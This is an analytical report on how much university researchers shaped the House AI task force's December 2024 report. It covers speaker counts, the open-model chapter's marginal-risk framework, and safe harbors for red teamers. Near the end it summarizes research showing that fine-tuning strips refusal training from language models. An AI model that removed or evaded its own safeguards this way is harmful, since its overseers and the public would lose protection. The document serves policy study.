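# Academic input to the 2024 House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

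## The task force, its report, and how to judge influence on it

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 US representatives, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, who studied AI policy from February to December 2024. They consulted more than 100 outside experts, including university researchers, and on 17 December 2024 they published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Academics had a stake in much of the report, which covers federal support for AI research, AI models that anyone can download, and the dangers of the most capable systems. How far academics shaped it is hard to establish because the task force did part of its work in private and many other people had an interest in the same text.

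### Creation and working methods

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the task force on 20 February 2024, and each appointed half of its members. The chair was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had a master's degree in AI and had run a video game company. The co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science. According to the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the members were to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI while considering what "guardrails" the country might need. The two leaders wanted the task force to consult the House committees with authority over AI and to produce a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals.

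Congress had by then produced many AI bills but few AI laws. Its legislative push was stalling, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024), and The Hill later counted more than 100 AI bills in that session, most of which failed. AI was also hard to legislate on because it affects medicine, banking, defense, farming and copyright, which are each handled by a different committee. The task force's 24 members came from 20 House committees, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). House leaders have long used task forces for this sort of problem. *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (Oleszek, 1999), a paper for Congress's research service, describes them as flexible devices for issues that do not fit neatly within one committee's territory. It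 also records committee chairs' dislike of task forces, including one chairman's complaint in 1991 about a contagious "task force disease".

Obernolte said in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* that the AI task force met 25 times in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) gives the same number and describes the meetings as hearings and roundtables. The first was a closed meeting in Johnson's office. Obernolte explained in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* that members should feel free to ask questions that might expose "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". More formal sessions with witnesses would follow. Obernolte also dropped the usual practice of running meetings by seniority and party. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat on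 the task force, told Bloomberg Government that this made for "a pretty collaborative environment".

Obernolte wanted every member and both party leaders to sign off on the report, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported before publication. An argument therefore had to be acceptable to 26 politicians before it could appear. At about the same time, the members were discussing 13 AI bills that the task force might support by name. Bill Foster, a Democratic member, said in FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report, eyes future work* that the final recommendations mostly flag issues for Congress to consider, whereas earlier drafts had singled out individual pieces of legislation. An expert's proposal could therefore have persuaded several members and entered a draft, then been dropped without leaving a trace in the final version.

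### The report and its principles

*Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarizes each of the report's fifteen chapters. Their topics include government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, data privacy, national security, small business, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The report groups its findings and recommendations by chapter. The chapter on research, development and standards covers federal research funding, and the one on open and closed systems covers downloadable models. No chapter is named after catastrophic risk or frontier models. The most useful of the six appendices here is Appendix II, which lists the task force's events and the people who spoke at them. Another appendix lists areas the task force left for future exploration.

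The official text gives two totals for its recommendations, 85 in the co-chairs' opening letter and 89 in the introduction. Both numbers have since circulated. Kudrin and colleagues use 85, while Obernolte has said "over 80". The share of recommendations that match what academics wanted therefore depends a little on which total one uses.

Seven principles precede the chapters. Four are broad enough that few people would object to them: promote innovation, protect against risks and harms, make good use of AI in government, and keep humans at the center of policy. The other three commit the task force to a particular way of regulating.

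- **Issue novelty.** Before writing a new law, Congress should ask whether AI has created a new problem or whether an old problem has only taken a new form, in which case existing law may cover it. A swindle that uses a cloned voice, for instance, is still fraud.
- **Sector-by-sector regulation.** Existing regulators should handle AI within their own fields, and Congress should give them the means to do so. Obernolte's argument, in remarks to The Ripon Society, is that risk depends on use: a fault that would be unacceptable in a medical device may be harmless in a video game.
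- **An incremental approach.** Congress should legislate in steps as the technology and the understanding of it develop. Obernolte contrasted this with the European Union's single large AI law and told the audience at a Politico conference to expect a few bills over ten years, according to MeriTalk.

Under these three principles, anyone who asks for a new, general rule has to show that the problem is new, that no existing regulator can deal with it, and that it cannot wait. A researcher who wants a federal research program therefore faces a much easier task than one who wants Congress to regulate the most capable models across every use.

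### What the report can and cannot do

The report is advisory, so it changes no law, commits no money and does not bind any agency or company. The task force had little formal standing. *House Practice*, the Government Publishing Office's procedural manual, divides House committees into standing, select and joint committees, and a task force is none of these. Task forces inside committees have no formal authority under the standing rules unless the House establishes them, and the leaders' announcement of the AI task force does not mention a House vote. Obernolte wanted to turn the group into a select committee, which normally requires a House resolution. In early 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the existing committees were resisting because they feared losing jurisdiction.

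The report has no force of its own, so later Congresses decide what happens to its recommendations. Obernolte called it "a giant to-do list", and Lieu, in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, called it "only the first step". Six months later, Congress had acted on few of the recommendations. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, said in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025) that colleagues had reintroduced the related bills but that no committee had taken them up. The same month, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that Congress had enacted no law giving broad authority to regulate AI. In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 proposals that, according to the Office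 of Ted Lieu, would carry out many of the recommendations.

The task force's report has some use as a reference text. A later House hearing record reprints its entire discussion of federal preemption. But a researcher whose argument got into the report has influenced a document that lawmakers may consult, which is much less than influencing the law.

### Four terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Newer models have since surpassed the frontier models that the task force heard about in 2024.

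An **open model** is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users access the model through the developer's service. Some writers call a model open when its code is public, but the policy dispute is mostly about the weights.

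**Catastrophic risk** means the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control. **Near-term harm** means damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy or faked intimate images. In another MeriTalk article, Obernolte draws a similar line, but by urgency rather than severity. He separates short-term harms, which lawmakers need to mitigate, from medium- and long-term harms, on which they can take more time. The two divisions overlap but are not the same, because a catastrophic risk might be close at hand. Experts disagreed partly about whether one is.

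### A four-step test for influence

A researcher influenced the report if the report would have read differently without that researcher's work or advice. Nobody can rerun 2024 to find out, and so the case has to rest on indirect evidence. Four questions help to sort it:

1. Was the researcher heard?
2. Was the work cited?
3. Does the report's wording or reasoning match the researcher's?
4. Could another source explain the match?

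The main evidence for the first is Appendix II, which can prove that a named person spoke at a named event, but not what the person said, how members reacted, or whether anyone remembered it when the drafting began. There appears to be no published transcript or collection of written statements from the task force's own sessions, and what the public knows of the closed first meeting comes from what Johnson and Obernolte told reporters afterwards. Ordinary committee hearings are much better documented. For example, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, appeared before a House oversight subcommittee in March 2024, and his eight-page statement is publicly available, Thierer (2024), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*. Where such statements exist, they are a fair substitute because they show what an expert was arguing in the same year, though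 not what the expert told the task force.

Being on the list in Appendix II does not show that someone influenced the report. Thierer is on it, and the task force still did not give him what he wanted. In *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), a podcast released three days after the report, he discussed his primary concern, which was that the report did not deal adequately with the growing patchwork of state AI laws. Researchers missing from the list may also have reached the task force, because members consulted people on their own. For example, Kudrin and colleagues mention that Ami Bera, a Democratic member and a doctor, sent a request for information to healthcare organizations.

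Citations are firmer evidence than attendance because anyone can check the footnotes against the works they name. A footnote shows that whoever drafted or revised the passage knew of the work and thought it relevant, but not how that person found it. Lieu described the report as the product of "conversations with experts, extensive research, and analysis among Task Force members" and thanked the staff for their work on it. Staff who do extensive research read papers by academics who never appeared on a panel, so a citation may come from a staff member's reading rather than a meeting. In that case the work still influenced the report, but the citation is not evidence that consulting academics made a difference. A footnote may also cite a paper only for a statistic, even if the report leaves out the paper's main argument or the task force rejected it.

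The third question takes the most reading. It means comparing a passage of the report with something the researcher wrote or said earlier, and looking for features that few other people shared, such as an unusual phrase, a particular number, or a chain of reasons in the same order. Agreement on a conclusion is weak evidence. Thousands of people wanted the government to spend more on AI research, so a recommendation to do so could reflect the views of any of them. Only a text from before December 2024 could have shaped the report, and only one from before a panel can show what the speaker probably brought to it. The common mistake is to credit one researcher with ideas that were widely discussed in Washington that year. But a researcher may have influenced the report even if no match turns up, because twenty-six people had to approve the text, and that sort of editing tends to remove distinctive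 wording.

Even a close match may have another origin, so the last step is to check earlier bills, agency documents, company submissions, think-tank papers and the members' own statements. For example, the National AI Research Resource is a shared federal pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot version on 24 January 2024, almost four weeks before the task force existed, and Obernolte had supported a bill to make it permanent. A recommendation to make it permanent would therefore not by itself show that universities had influenced the task force. Lieu was already describing an incremental approach nine days after the announcement, when Axios (2024) quoted him as expecting "a multiyear process with different bills each year addressing different topics". Sector-by-sector regulation was already under discussion at the first meeting,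 as the alternative to what Obernolte called a European-style licensing scheme. Experts may have strengthened the members' belief in these ideas, but they are unlikely to have introduced them.

An alternative source for a passage weakens a claim of influence but does not refute it. Several sources may have shaped the same passage, and the alternative source may itself rest on academic work, as when an agency report draws on university studies. In that case the researchers did have an effect, but indirectly and not through the task force's own consultation. The public record supports a claim of influence most strongly when a researcher spoke to the task force, the footnotes cite that researcher's work, and the text contains the researcher's unusual argument with no other plausible origin. Stronger evidence would have to come from drafts, notes or accounts from the people who wrote the passage.

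## How many academics were heard, and on what

Appendix II of the task force's report lists outside speakers under 16 headings. A first count gives 58 named people, of whom seven (12 percent) are professors: Feizi, Friedler, Hartzog, Johnson, Malin, Rothman and Tegmark. The share depends on who counts as an academic, and it covers only the people named in the appendix. The task force said it consulted "over one hundred" experts in total.

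### The count

The seven professors are clearly academics, and four other people arguably are. Helen Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University whose work resembles that of a think tank. Sara Murray is a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and her job includes overseeing AI in the university's hospitals. The other two are research scientists at national laboratories, which serve the federal government.

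| Group | People | Share of the 58 | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 7 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Toner and Murray | 2 | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| National-laboratory scientists | 2 | 3.4% | 19.0% |
| Companies, trade bodies, think tanks, advocacy groups and government | 47 | 81.0% | 100% |

The appropriate share depends on the question. A count of how often members heard from people employed to do research might include all eleven, or 19 percent of the named speakers. A measure of universities' influence should exclude the national-laboratory scientists, because their laboratories have their own interests in federal AI policy. That leaves nine people, or 16 percent. The strictest reading of "university researcher" includes only the seven professors. Three of them hold posts in computer science, so academic computer scientists made up only 5 percent of the named speakers.

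A small miscount of the named speakers would change the academic share less than the choice of who counts as an academic. The professors' share would be 13 percent if there were 55 names and 11 percent if there were 61. Counting all eleven researchers instead of only the professors adds seven percentage points. On every definition, about four in five of the named speakers came from outside universities.

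No particular share of academics is obviously correct. A panel on small business needs people who know how small businesses use software, and professors may not be the best source. The low share is more of a problem where members had to judge a technical claim, such as how well a tool detects faked images. Companies often know the most about such questions, but they also have products to sell.

### Where the academics sat

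The professors usually sat one to a panel, so the seven of them cannot have covered even half of the 16 headings. A single professor could challenge a company's account, but members could not tell from one professor whether other scholars agreed. Academics disagreed sharply, for example, about the risks of the most capable models.

The three panels with named speakers but no academics were civil rights, financial services and small business. The absence is most surprising for civil rights, because university researchers have done much of the work on bias in automated decisions. Friedler, a computer scientist known for research on fairness in algorithms, was one of the seven professors but spoke under another heading.

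The civil rights panel is also one of the few that a participant's organization has described in public. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*, the group's president, Damon Hewitt, spoke to lawmakers on that panel. The group had published a model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act, the year before, and it used its response to the report to press for another, the AI Civil Rights Act. Members therefore heard about discrimination by AI systems from people who had legislation ready, but nobody on that panel measured such discrimination as their main job.

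The academics also came from different fields. Hartzog teaches law and Tegmark is a physicist. Legal scholars were useful because the task force had to decide whether existing law already covered a problem, and a physicist can know a lot about AI. But only three of the 58 people listed were computer science professors, so members had few chances to ask technical questions of an academic who works on AI systems full time.

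### What the list lacks

Some gaps in Appendix II concern panels without academics. Others concern speakers whose names are missing or subjects that had no panel.

| Subject | What Appendix II shows | Professors named |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | A panel with named speakers | None |
| Financial services | A panel with named speakers | None |
| Small business | A panel with named speakers | None |
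| National security | Sessions without names | Unknown |
| Research funding | No panel | None |
| Frontier-model safety | No panel | None |

The missing names in the national security sessions may have an ordinary explanation, such as officials speaking on condition of anonymity. Without those names, it is impossible to tell whether any university researchers took part, so the sessions can't be counted as either including or excluding academics.

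Another nameless entry refers to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs and assesses technology for Congress. GAO (2025) reported that its experts took part in a roundtable on AI in health care with the task force's staff in June 2024, and in a separate one on the same subject with committee staff. The speakers were therefore government employees advising aides. In September 2024 GAO published a two-page paper on generative AI in health care, noting that most of the tools remained largely untested in real-life settings. Such papers typically take three months to prepare, so GAO was probably working on it around the time of the roundtable. The paper is a reasonable guide to what GAO's experts knew that summer, though it does not record what they told the aides.

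The GAO entry also makes it harder to compare the headings with the task force's meetings. Obernolte mentioned 25 meetings to The Ripon Society, nine more than the number of headings. This difference does not mean that exactly nine meetings are missing from the appendix, because a roundtable with staff may not have counted as a task force meeting, and one heading may cover several sessions.

Research funding is a more serious gap because universities had so much at stake. In *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers, described the chapter on research, development and standards as the one "of most immediate importance" to its members. That chapter supports federal funding for fundamental AI research at universities. Yet no panel in Appendix II deals with research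 funding, so the list shows no session at which university researchers were invited to argue for it. A speaker on another panel could have raised the subject in passing. Members also knew about it from their committee work, and some had already sponsored bills on it.

The task force held no panel on frontier-model safety either. Tegmark and Toner, who were both on the list, had written and spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, so the task force had access to people who knew the subject. It also held a round of meetings with the chief executives of AI companies. But no session brought several researchers together to argue about what the most capable models could do, how to test them, or how likely a catastrophe was. Experts disagreed a great deal about the subject, and without such a session the task force was poorly placed to find out why.

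Early in 2024, Obernolte had expected a more systematic process. He told Fox News that the task force would first identify the broad "pillars" of a regulatory framework from members' concerns, then hold "maybe a hearing or two" on each. If members chose subjects this way, the gaps may reflect what they worried about, or what they thought they already understood. The absence of a panel on research funding could mean that nobody needed persuading.

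The Senate left a fuller record of a similar exercise. Its bipartisan AI working group held a series of forums and published its conclusions in May 2024, seven months before the House report. More than 150 experts took part, according to *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose appendix lists all attendees and links to their written statements. In one of these, *AI Insight Forum Remarks*, Kofi Nyarko, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Morgan State University, spoke for historically Black colleges and universities as well as for Morgan State. Readers can therefore compare Nyarko's remarks with the Senate group's conclusions, but Appendix II of the House report has no links to statements from its seven professors.

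### Consultations outside the list

Academics also met members and their aides at events not listed in Appendix II. The best documented was an AI boot camp for congressional staff at Stanford University in August 2024. House rules require a disclosure when an outside sponsor pays for staff travel, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) comes with a participant list and a syllabus. The final list has 16 House staff members, including aides to Johnson, Jeffries, and two task force members, Laurel Lee and Anna Eshoo.

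The first day's syllabus alone lists at least seven professors, as many as Appendix II lists for the whole year. Five of the seven had appointments in computer science, one of them a courtesy appointment. The sessions covered safe and robust AI, data, computing power and foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's research center on foundation models, was to explain what it takes to build one and what consequences to expect. So the aides who went to Stanford were due to get more technical teaching from academics in one afternoon than members could have gotten from the named panels.

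It is unclear how much of this reached the report. None of the 16 participants is among the staff the task force thanked for work on the report, so they were probably not its main drafters. Obernolte wanted both Johnson and Jeffries to approve the text, and each had an aide among the participants. Three days with Stanford faculty could have changed how those aides read a draft, but there is no record of whether either reviewed one.

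Individual members also met academics. On 20 February 2024, the day Johnson and Jeffries announced the task force, Valerie Foushee attended a roundtable at North Carolina Central University on government use of AI, a subject that later had its own chapter in the task force's report. The Daily Tar Heel's *NC Representatives host Biden administration senior officers, discuss AI* (2024) reported that the participants included faculty from that university, Duke, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and North Carolina State. Foushee said at the event that she would be joining the task force. But she had organized the roundtable with another North Carolina representative, Deborah Ross, who was not on the task force. The faculty were speaking with only one future member, so there is no reason to count them among the task force's own experts.

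University announcements need similar care, because many describe congressional briefings unrelated to the task force. Vanderbilt University's *Expert Jules White advises Congressional staff on AI impact in higher education* (2024) describes a panel of computer scientists at a May briefing for Senate staff. The university's *Vanderbilt experts discuss the future of AI at congressional briefing* (2024) describes a November event on Capitol Hill, where Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, and Jesse Spencer-Smith of Vanderbilt's Data Science Institute spoke to staff from both parties. Either event may have informed someone who later talked to a task force member, but the briefings are not evidence that the task force consulted Vanderbilt.

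Organizations could also write to the co-chairs. On 6 May 2024, a coalition sent them R Street Institute's *A Pro-Innovation Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a letter favoring flexible rules that would leave room for innovation. R Street, the think tank where Thierer works, also had two experts among the speakers named in Appendix II, compared with seven professors from all the country's universities.

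In EDSAFE AI Alliance's *Member Briefing on AI in Education* (2024), a letter dated 1 October, 18 organizations urged Obernolte and Lieu to hold a briefing for members on AI in education. They recommended consulting people from schools and higher education, and offered to suggest experts. The request implies that they did not think education had received enough attention by then, less than three months before the task force published its report. Most of the signatories were school, education-policy and technology groups, and no university signed in its own name. The letter does not show whether the task force heard from anyone in higher education.

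In November 2024, dozens of universities joined technology companies in asking House and Senate party leaders to pass the bill that would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Two of those leaders, Johnson and Jeffries, were due to approve the task force's report within weeks, though the appeal was not addressed to the task force itself.

Two associations that represent university research, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Computing Research Association (CRA), mention no meeting with the task force or submission to it in their responses to its report. AAU's *House AI Task Force Report Underscores Importance of University Research* welcomes what the report offers universities and covers its passages on federal grants, computing power and training. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that the associations had no contact with the task force, since an association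 summarizing a report for its members has little reason to list its own meetings.

### The gap between 58 and "over one hundred"

If "over one hundred" refers to different people, the task force consulted at least 101 experts and left at least 43 of them unnamed. If the total was exactly 101, the professors' share was between 7 percent (7 people), if none of the 43 unnamed experts was a professor, and 50 percent (50 people), if all of them were. A larger total widens the range. With 120 experts, it is 6 to 58 percent.

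The top of that range is unrealistic. Some of the 43 unnamed experts spoke on national security or came from GAO, and many of those were probably officials. If professors were as common among the 43 as among the 58 people on the list, there were about five more, for a total of 12. For professors to have made up a quarter of all 101, 19 of the unnamed experts, or 44 percent, would have had to be professors, more than three times the rate among those listed. That could have happened if members and staff relied on academics for informal advice and on companies and advocates for panels, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

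The larger total may also come from a different way of counting, such as including people who advised only the staff or counting someone twice who came to two events. If so, fewer than 43 people are missing, and the named speakers are a better guide to the whole group.

The 12 percent figure describes only the named speakers. Extending it to all the experts consulted would require knowing who the others were.

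## Open models: where the report's case against restrictions came from

No professor spoke at the task force's panel on open models. Members heard from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models; the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy; and CSET, the Georgetown research group where Helen Toner works. The chapter that followed still relies on the idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. A group led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford had worked out this idea in detail earlier that year. It probably reached the task force mainly through a Commerce Department report, and the conclusion became firmer along the way.

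### The chapter and its sources

The chapter treats openness as a range. At one end, a company keeps its model entirely to itself. Closed models that outsiders can use through the company's service are next, followed by models with downloadable weights. At the far end, developers also publish their code and training data.

Anyone with a model's weights can freely fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little more on new examples. A hospital might do this to improve the model's medical vocabulary, but a criminal might use it to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

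The task force discussed three kinds of risk, with passages on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats and on cyberattacks. Its two findings were that open models "encourage innovation and competition" and that the evidence did not justify restricting them. Its four recommendations were to encourage innovation and competition in AI models, to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats, to judge CBRN threats by what a system can do, and to keep monitoring the risks of open models. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) highlighted the warning that Congress should not burden developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk".

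The chapter's 19 notes cite about 16 distinct works, four of them led by university researchers. Three university-led papers bear most directly on the chapter's arguments: one on marginal risk, one on protecting people who test AI systems, and one on fine-tuning. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist who worked at Stanford and then Princeton, co-wrote all three, and nine people co-wrote both the marginal-risk paper and the one on protecting testers. None of the seven professors named in Appendix II co-wrote any of the three.

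### Marginal risk as the researchers defined it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published the marginal-risk paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in February 2024. They wanted to explain why experts disagreed so much about the dangers of open models, and concluded that people were comparing different things. For instance, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. This will alarm someone who looks only at the model's answers, but anyone who checks whether the same information is already on the internet may conclude that the model changes little.

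The comparison had appeared in an earlier Stanford policy brief, whose main lesson, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), was to think about open models in terms of marginal risk. The February paper turned that advice into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modeling in computer security. One case the researchers worked through was using AI to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit.

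1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse and the people who might attempt it. In this case, attackers ranging from lone hackers to state-sponsored groups automate the search for flaws.
2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free program for testing break-ins. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
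3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Defenders can run the same tools first, protect their systems in several layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer for this purpose, because a company can't easily tell whether a customer who asks for flaws wants to fix them or exploit them.
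5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Language models help defenders too. Other researchers had already used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and will spend money on using them. It also assumes that the balance between attack and defense will not shift dramatically as models improve.

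The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, but they reached the opposite conclusion about faked intimate images. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open model let someone with no skill produce them of a particular person, and there were already real victims. The framework therefore does not always favor open models. Still, the researchers thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, some of which run on a phone. They recommended acting against models tailored to make such images and against distributing the images.

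Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. They advised governments to fund independent research and to consider further measures if it showed significant marginal risk. In the meantime, they said, governments should avoid placing heavy burdens on open developers without good justification, which leaves it to anyone who wants new rules to show that they are needed.

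### The Commerce Department's report

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to study open models. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy. It received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) takes marginal risk as its method and applies the same comparison to benefits. For a risk to count as marginal, it had to meet three conditions:

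- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for these powerful models than for other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

The first two conditions follow the academic definition closely. The third reflects the practical problem that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so a restriction works best on unreleased models.

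The method's academic origin is easy to document in this case. NTIA cites the paper by Kapoor and colleagues as a source for the marginal-risk framework, cites it again on hacking tools, and quotes its remarks on the disadvantages that open developers face. Bommasani and others also submitted a comment recommending the approach. One endnote quotes 17 comments on marginal risk, including those of Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and several civil-society groups. One of the 17, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Kapoor by name. By the summer of 2024, the concept had many supporters in industry as well as academia, and some of them had business reasons to favor it.

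NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to prepare for the possibility that it would have to. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed.

An appendix uses weapons as a template for the kind of evidence that would justify a change of policy. In that example, the government should consider restricting either language models or materials if someone with a specialized master's degree could use a model to make a weapon with materials from a specialist supplier who faced no legal restrictions.

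### What the task force changed

The task force wrote that there is "currently no reason to impose restrictions" on open models. This claim about risk and the task force's claim about benefits are both stronger than those in the two earlier documents.

| Document | Evidence of added risk | Policy on restrictions | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | Too weak to characterize most of the risks | Consider further measures if research shows significant marginal risk | Significant in theory, but the economic gains are largely undocumented |
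| NTIA, July 2024 | Not sufficient to settle the question either way | None "at this time", with the option kept open | Wide-ranging, but hard to weigh against the risks |
| Task force, December 2024 | Not enough to justify restrictions | "Currently no reason" to impose them | Open models "encourage innovation and competition" |

The task force wrote that there was currently no reason for restrictions, whereas NTIA had found insufficient evidence for them. NTIA had also warned that evidence of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was public, when restrictions would come too late. A legislator could take that warning seriously and still decide against restrictions, as NTIA did, but the task force's sentence left it out. The word "currently" and the recommendation to keep monitoring reduce the difference, but someone who read only that sentence would not learn that the Commerce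 Department considered the question unsettled.

The task force similarly presented the benefits of open models as fact. Kapoor and colleagues had noted that many of the economic benefits depend on whether open models actually lower costs and widen choice, and they urged competition regulators to measure whether this happens. The benefits may well be real, since people can build products on models they can download, but the researchers had asked for evidence of both the benefits and the risks.

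NTIA's position had begun to sound more certain before the task force wrote anything. In its press release for the July report, NTIA (2024) described the recommendations as "embracing openness in artificial intelligence" while also calling for active monitoring. The headline of the fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day announced "monitoring, but not mandating restrictions". Both are fair summaries of the recommendation, but neither conveys how uncertain the agency was. Staff who relied on them could have reached a conclusion close to the task force's sentence.

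Mozilla's reaction supports the view that the case against restrictions reached the task force mainly through the Commerce Department's NTIA report. Mozilla (2024) agreed with the task force that there was insufficient evidence to justify restrictions and wrote that the finding echoed NTIA's report. Mozilla was in a good position to notice the similarity because it had told NTIA that debates about the safety of open AI should center on marginal risk, and had then spoken to the task force.

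The same idea may also have reached the task force through the panel. The Kapoor paper had 25 authors, including one at Hugging Face and another at Mozilla AI, a company that Mozilla founded. Toner had given the authors extensive feedback. Three of the four organizations on the panel therefore had some connection to people who knew the framework well. Another co-author, Percy Liang, was on the program of the Stanford boot camp for congressional aides in August 2024. This does not prove that anyone explained marginal risk to the task force, but members had several chances to hear the academics' argument from people who were not professors.

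University researchers can reasonably be credited with the method behind this chapter, though companies and civil-society groups were saying much the same thing and helped spread it. The task force itself drew the unqualified conclusion. That conclusion fits the members' general preference for focusing on demonstrable harms over speculative ones, so we don't need an academic source to explain it.

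### Safe harbors for people who test AI systems

Basing policy on evidence of harm requires that people be free to look for that evidence. The chapter touches on this through technical safe harbors, an idea that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed in March 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. AI companies' terms of service often forbid what this requires, such as trying to make a model produce abusive content. The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator copied existing works lost access repeatedly.

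The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, the company also promises not to suspend testers' accounts for the research. Because a company may struggle to tell researchers from criminals, the proposal would let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The researchers behind the proposal suggested the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a place to try out advance approval.

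The idea of a safe harbor is easier to trace than marginal risk. Legal protection for good-faith testers had a long history in computer security, and other scholars had proposed it for research on social media. The phrase *technical* safe harbor is much rarer in AI testing, so its appearance in the chapter suggests that the idea came from this group of researchers. It could plausibly have reached Congress through *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a short June 2024 policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization. The memo noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but that AI safety research did not yet have the same protection. Staff may have found the memo before the paper, but the same researchers wrote both.

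Sorelle Friedler, one of the seven professors the task force heard from, is another possible link. Longpre and colleagues quote Friedler and co-authors as saying that outside red teams need full access to the systems they test. This shows a shared concern, but it doesn't show that Friedler raised safe harbors with the task force.

The proposal mainly concerned closed models, since anyone can test downloaded weights on their own computer without an account to lose. It asked companies for voluntary commitments and gave governments a smaller role, such as clarifying when testing that produces illegal content is a crime. The task force weakened the proposal by putting it in a chapter about open models and not making it the subject of any of the four recommendations.

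Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* later found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection to outside testers, and it urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, launched a standard set of protections for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). The standard is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* noted, so it protects researchers only where a company has adopted it.

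### Fine-tuning and lost safeguards

The chapter's warning that fine-tuning can strip a model's safeguards has an experimental basis. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Meta's Llama-2, an open one, both of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned the models on small sets of examples, then gave them 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibited. Another model, GPT-4, rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

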